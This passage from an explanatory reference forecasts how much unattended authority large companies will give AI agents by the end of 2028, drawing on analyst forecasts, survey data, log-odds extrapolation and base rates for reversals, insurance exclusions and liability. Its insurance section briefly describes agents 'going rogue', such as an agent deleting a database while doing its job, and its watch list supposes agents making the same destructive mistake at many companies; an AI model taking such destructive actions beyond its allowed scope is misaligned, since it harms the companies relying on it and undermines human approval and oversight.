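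In November 2025, the two camps set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that industries would hand over tasks gradually as they became convinced that AI was reliable, at least until it could do virtually everything that top human workers can. They also agreed that existing AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. But they expected AI to be unable to work autonomously for long periods until it reached the level of top human workers, and evidence has since gone against this expectation. By May 2026, in the newsletter named after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged mounting evidence that agents could work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

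Narayanan's July 2026 lecture makes a narrower claim, that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without human involvement. Most of the evidence fits. Trading programs are automated and high-stakes but built for one purpose. Claude Code often runs unattended, but mainly on code that programmers can test and restore. However, the 29% of Illumio's respondents who were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised may be willing to accept all three. Narayanan's claim is about what works, and some companies will learn its limits by trying agents that have all three properties.

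Slow adoption would not delay attacks as much. Kapoor and Narayanan drew this distinction themselves in replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the economy but is more worried about AI's dangers. An attacker need not retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new capability. A serious attack through an agent could therefore come while most hospitals and banks still closely supervise their own agents, and it would influence whether they loosen that supervision.

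## A worked forecast to the end of 2028

IDC and Gartner publish many forecasts about AI agents, but few of them concern what companies will permit. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) predicts more than a billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, carrying out over 217 billion actions a day, or about 217 per agent. It does not predict how many of those actions people will approve.

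Other forecasts cover spending or product features. Gartner (2026) expected spending on agent software to rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5%. Neither figure measures how much authority customers give the agents.

### Forecasts that come closer to authority

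In June, Gartner (2025) predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, compared with none in 2024. This forecast concerns authority, but nobody can calculate the share because nobody has a list of all the decisions people make at work. Sorting an email would also count as much as restarting a bank's server. The same month, Gartner forecast that agents would augment or automate half of business decisions. This larger share includes decisions that people still make themselves, such as when a manager reads an agent's summary and then decides.

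Gartner also forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Projects cancelled because of cost don't count as withdrawn permissions.

The published forecast most directly about permission came in May 2026. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they found only after incidents in live use. On Gartner's four-level scale, a company could demote an agent from acting alone within set limits to needing approval for every action. But a company that demotes one agent out of 50 counts as much as one that demotes them all, so the forecast could prove correct in a year when companies gave agents much more authority overall.

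Forecasting platforms have mostly asked about use. Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024) gives an estimate of 84% for 2030, from 20 forecasters whose answers date from late 2024. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 8% of American work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*

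One question on Manifold does concern authority. In *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*, people betting play money put the chance at 31% that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would report by the end of 2027 that AI had fully managed such a run, with no person approving individual steps. Hardly anyone had traded on it, and the run's minimum cost is $1 million in the title but $10 million in the detailed rules. The 31% is therefore very weak evidence, although a well-written version of the question would be useful.

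The Forecasting Research Institute's highlights from a mid-2026 survey include no question on agents' permissions, but they cover events that could affect those permissions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens by then, the experts put the chance of its coming by 2031 at about one in four, which implies an overall chance of roughly one in six by 2031. They also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Such a restriction would not stop companies from giving more authority to the agents they already had.

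### How earlier forecasts fared

Gartner checked 400 of its 1992 planning assumptions in 1997 and judged 71% of them correct, according to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* Gartner graded itself, and some of the assumptions may have been easy to get right. Computerworld's own review found that analysts did well on established technologies and worse on new ones, and predicted the direction of a change better than its size or timing. IDC, however, expected shipments of Novell's server software to grow 25% in 1997, and they fell 9.4%.

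IDC made a larger error in 2011, according to Tech Monitor, when it predicted that Microsoft's phone software would overtake Apple's by 2016. At the end of 2016, Microsoft's had less than 1% of the market. Gartner's 2013 forecast about personal phones also proved too high. But IDC underestimated Microsoft's server software in the 1990s, so analysts err in both directions. This is more a reason to widen the range around their forecasts than to lower them all.

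Analysts have been forecasting agents' authority for over a decade. Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2020 autonomous software agents outside human control would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. These agents were to hold money themselves, so Gartner's definition excluded ordinary trading programs, which worked under human-controlled mechanisms. Nobody seems to have measured the result, but 5% was almost certainly far too high. Even in 2025, purchases that an agent completed from start to finish were still a small fraction of online sales, according to State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*

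More recent forecasts are no easier to score. Forrester predicted that three in four companies that built ambitious agent systems on their own would fail. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* counts this as a success, citing an MIT report that 95% of organizations investing in generative AI had no return and estimating that agents were doing about as badly. But the MIT figure covers all generative AI, and a company can build a working agent without making money from it.

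### Four questions that data could settle

A useful question names an action, a group of companies and a date. These four would show whether permissions are loosening:

1. At the end of 2028, what share of companies with at least 1,000 employees let an AI agent make some kind of consequential change to live systems, such as deploying code or granting access, without a person approving each change?
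2. At the same date, what share let an agent send an outside party more than $10,000 in one payment without a person approving it?
3. Will a government or regulator in the United States, Britain or the EU ban AI agents across a whole sector, with a ban that begins by the end of 2028 and lasts at least two years?
4. Will a regulator or a major AI supplier withdraw a narrower permission from its customers or regulated firms, such as running a coding agent with no permission checks, over the same period and for as long?

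Because of the two-year threshold, the last two questions may stay open until the end of 2030.

Surveys could answer the questions about production changes and payments if they asked companies what they allow now, instead of what they would be comfortable with. Published rules would be better evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes that organizations doing AI research publish "AI permission lists" showing how much human approval is required for each action, such as changing production code or starting a training run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests also measuring how much computing power agents can use for experiments without approval.

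A bank could publish a similar list for payments, but many companies may not have one. Zorz reported that when Illumio asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular answer.

### Extrapolating in log-odds

The question about production changes has the most data, so it is the one worked out in full here. All estimates from here on are this reference's own. The calculation starts from about 30%, because 29% of Illumio's respondents were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised.

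The growth rate comes from cloud computing. RightScale (2017) reported that the share of enterprises with more than 1,000 virtual machines in public clouds rose from 13% in 2015 to 17% in 2016. New practices usually spread slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the end. Extrapolating in log-odds produces that S-shaped curve, whereas adding four percentage points every year would produce a straight line.

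If a share is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). A share of 50% has log-odds of zero, smaller shares have negative log-odds and larger shares have positive ones. The calculation has three steps:

1. The log-odds of 13% are ln(0.13/0.87), or −1.901. Those of 17% are −1.586. The rise in one year was therefore 0.315.
2. The log-odds of 30% are −0.847. Two years at the same pace add 0.630, which gives −0.217.
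3. To turn log-odds *x* back into a share, calculate 1/(1+e⁻ˣ). For −0.217, the result is about 45%.

At twice the pace, the share would reach about 60%. Neither result is a forecast yet, because both depend on how accurate the input numbers are.

### Why the range has to be wide

The starting figure measures what managers would accept. The estimate of actual practice in late 2026 was lower, at 25%, with a plausible range of 15% to 35%. At the cloud's pace, 15% would rise to 25% by the end of 2028, and 35% would rise to 50%.

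The slope is even less reliable. RightScale had only 306 enterprise respondents in 2015. Even if all 1,060 people in its 2016 survey had worked for enterprises, chance alone could have produced a gap larger than the reported four-point rise. Allowing for that sampling error, the annual rise in log-odds could be anything from slightly below zero to almost 0.7, which over two years would take 30% to between 28% and 63%. One year of change is also little basis for a two-year projection.

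The forecast also depends on the choice of reference class. A count of virtual machines measures how heavily companies used the cloud, not how much authority they gave to software. The table applies the pace of each of five earlier trends to the same starting point of 30%.

| Trend | Rise in log-odds per year | 30% becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| British businesses whose staff used personal devices, 2016 to 2021 | 0.02 | 31% |
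| Share of enterprise workloads in public clouds, 2022 to 2026 reports | 0.05 | 32% |
| Automated share of trading in metals futures, 2014–16 to 2016–18 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Enterprises with over 1,000 virtual machines in public clouds, 2015 to 2016 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Enterprises with over 1,000 virtual machines in private clouds, 2015 to 2016 | 0.47 | 52% |

Metals futures are arguably the best match, because firms in that market let software act without approval. But metals grew fastest of the six types of futures, and futures trading was already largely automated when the figures began. The two slowest trends also began at around half, when many of the companies most interested in the technology had probably already adopted it. The formula assumes that every company will eventually agree, so it will overshoot if a substantial minority never does.

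The central estimate is that 45% of large companies will allow unattended production changes at the end of 2028. The simple calculation gives the same figure by different reasoning. The central estimate starts from current practice, estimated at 25%, and assumes a rise of about 0.45 a year, close to the private-cloud pace. Agents should spread faster than public clouds did because suppliers can improve them, and loosen their default settings, for every customer at once.

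The 80% range is 25% to 70%, so the true figure should fall outside it about one time in five. The bottom would mean no net loosening in two years. The top is slightly above 66%, the result of starting at 35% and growing at twice the public-cloud pace.

### The chance of a reversal

None of the eight earlier cases ended with a whole sector giving up a technology for two years. That doesn't mean it can't happen, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a way to estimate the chance. If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (*k*+1)/(*n*+2), which is the same as adding one imaginary case in which the outcome occurred and one in which it did not. The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the record.

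The OpenClaw bans are too recent to classify, which leaves seven cases. None was a sector-wide reversal, so the rule gives (0+1)/(7+2), or 11%. Counting Samsung's chatbot ban as a reversal would double the figure to 22%, but the ban was one company's decision. Seven cases are too few to constrain the estimate much, and a true rate of 30% would still be compatible with seeing no reversals.

The list also favors technologies that companies accepted. A search for reversals, in which organizations permitted a technology and later abandoned it, would probably find some. Adding two such cases to the seven would raise the result to (2+1)/(9+2), or 27%.

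The short forecast period, by contrast, lowers the probability. The rule estimates how the next case will end, but most earlier cases unfolded over many years, and this ban would have to begin within about two. If the chance were spread evenly over a decade, 11% would shrink to about 2% and 27% to about 6%.

The estimated probability of a sector-wide ban on agents is 5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 12%. This is near the top of the adjusted figures because several sectors and three jurisdictions could each produce a ban, and many companies still have employees who could take the work back. It isn't higher because agents are now part of so many products that banning them all would disrupt ordinary work, and because even after the flash crash, regulators imposed conditions rather than a ban.

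A lasting withdrawal of a narrower permission is much more likely. Five of the seven limits compared earlier lasted at least two years, so the rule gives a new limit a (5+1)/(7+2), or 67%, chance of lasting that long. That is probably too high, because people remember long-lasting limits better, and 60% seems more reasonable. If there is about a two-in-three chance that a regulator or major supplier imposes such a limit by the end of 2028, the chance that one is imposed and lasts at least two years is about 40%. The plausible range is 20% to 65%.

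### Estimates for four kinds of work

A single figure for all companies would hide large differences between kinds of work. The estimates below are for the end of 2028 and cover large organizations that do each kind of work. Only the software estimate starts from survey data on a similar permission. The other three are based on judgments about how easily someone could limit or undo a mistake.

| Work | What the agent may do unattended | Central estimate | 80% range |
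|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Deploy some code changes to live systems | 55% | 30% to 75% |
| Customer service | Issue refunds or credits up to a fixed cap | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Payments | Send an outside party more than $10,000 | 10% | 3% to 25% |
| Safety-critical control | Operate equipment that could injure people | 3% | 1% to 10% |

The software estimate is higher than the 45% for all large companies because it excludes companies that write little of their own software. Zheng and colleagues treat an agent's changes to code under version control as reversible, although restoring the old code won't recover data that the new code has deleted.

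*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. The share giving high autonomy ranged from 53% for testing to 34% for planning, but autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. A company counts toward the estimate if even one team may deploy code this way, so a few enthusiastic teams could raise the total quickly.

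The best-known retreat from AI in customer service was at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. It paused some hiring and gave the work to AI, then started hiring people again after its chief executive said the AI's work was of lower quality, RCR Wireless reported. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. A company that rehires staff for difficult calls can still let an agent issue small refunds under a cap enforced by software.

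Forecasts about payments are more optimistic than the estimate here. Gartner (2025) expects agents to act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, but an agent that finds a supplier and fills in the order is an intermediary even if a manager approves the payment. Gartner also expects 22% of financial transactions to carry programmable terms by 2030, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Such terms could, for example, release money only when goods arrive, which would limit how much an agent could spend by mistake. The estimate here depends heavily on the $10,000 threshold and would be several times higher for payments under $100. It also excludes payroll and other payments that ordinary software makes under fixed rules.

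Safety-critical control has the lowest estimate because mistakes can injure workers, and injuries can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues' example of irreversible work is an agent that issues commands to an industrial chemical process. Factories and power stations already have automatic controllers that engineers can test against a fixed specification, so they have less to gain from an agent that chooses its own actions. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters named errors in critical infrastructure, along with cyberattacks, as the most likely source of a major AI harm event. One such event could keep this figure near zero for years.

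### Insurance exclusions and liability

Insurers could slow this loosening by adding AI exclusions, which are clauses stating that a policy will not pay for certain losses involving AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and through policies for professional mistakes. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) had described insurers preparing for this in August, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over what the new clauses cover.

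Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in the problem, but Lucas reports the same trend. Both also report that most companies have not noticed it. An exclusion can't make managers cautious if they don't know about it, so one well-publicized refusal to pay for an agent's mistake would probably affect permissions more than hundreds of unread clauses.

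Some insurers are moving the other way. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes why agents are difficult for insurers who have spent years defining a hack. An agent that deletes a database while doing its job may cause the same loss as a hacker, though nobody broke in. The startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

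Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 insurers, more than regulators, will drive how companies govern AI, because companies will have to meet strict standards to get cheaper cover. Insurers would then add conditions, much as the SEC did with brokers. Enforced limits and an insurer's approval could make cautious companies more willing to stop requiring human approval.

Court rulings are harder to interpret. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that regulators and courts had consistently held organizations responsible for the actions of the agents they deploy, but he cited no rulings. If an appeals court confirmed his view, cautious companies might keep more human approval steps, but suppliers would have less reason to restrict their products. If a court instead made a supplier pay for damage by a customer's agent, suppliers would probably tighten the default settings for everyone,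 which could reduce unattended work faster.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide. Gartner predicted that "death by AI" claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026, while SiliconANGLE's report of the same predictions gives 1,000. There is no agreed public count to check either figure against.

### Dated signs to watch

The table shows roughly how much each sign should change the 45% estimate for production changes, unless it names another estimate.

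| When | Sign | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 policy renewals | Most large companies' policies exclude losses from unattended agents | Down 5 points |
| January 2028 policy renewals | Major insurers cover such losses if companies enforce limits on agents | Up 5 points |
| October 2027 | A repeat of Illumio's survey finds at least 40% comfortable with unsupervised code changes | Up 8 points |
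| October 2027 | The same survey finds less than 32% | Down 8 points |
| End of 2027 | Companies that demoted agents after incidents outnumber those that gave agents more authority | Down 10 points |
| February and March 2028 | The Korean and Chinese OpenClaw bans are still in force after two years | Sector-wide ban rises from 5% to 6% |
| By mid-2028 | A US appeals court holds a supplier liable for damage by a customer's agent | Down 5 points |
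| Any time before the end of 2028 | Agents at 100 or more companies make the same destructive mistake within a week | Down 15 points, and sector-wide ban rises to 20% |

At the public-cloud pace, Illumio's 29% would reach about 36% by October 2027. With 1,100 respondents in each survey, chance could account for a change of almost four points, so a smaller rise would be weak evidence of a real change. Both surveys would also have to use the same wording for the results to be comparable.

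The changes in the table are guesses about what companies would do if something else happened first. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is still unsettled how well they handle conditional ones. Companies could already ask several AI forecasters the four main questions at little cost, and ask again after each sign to see whether the answers move by similar amounts.
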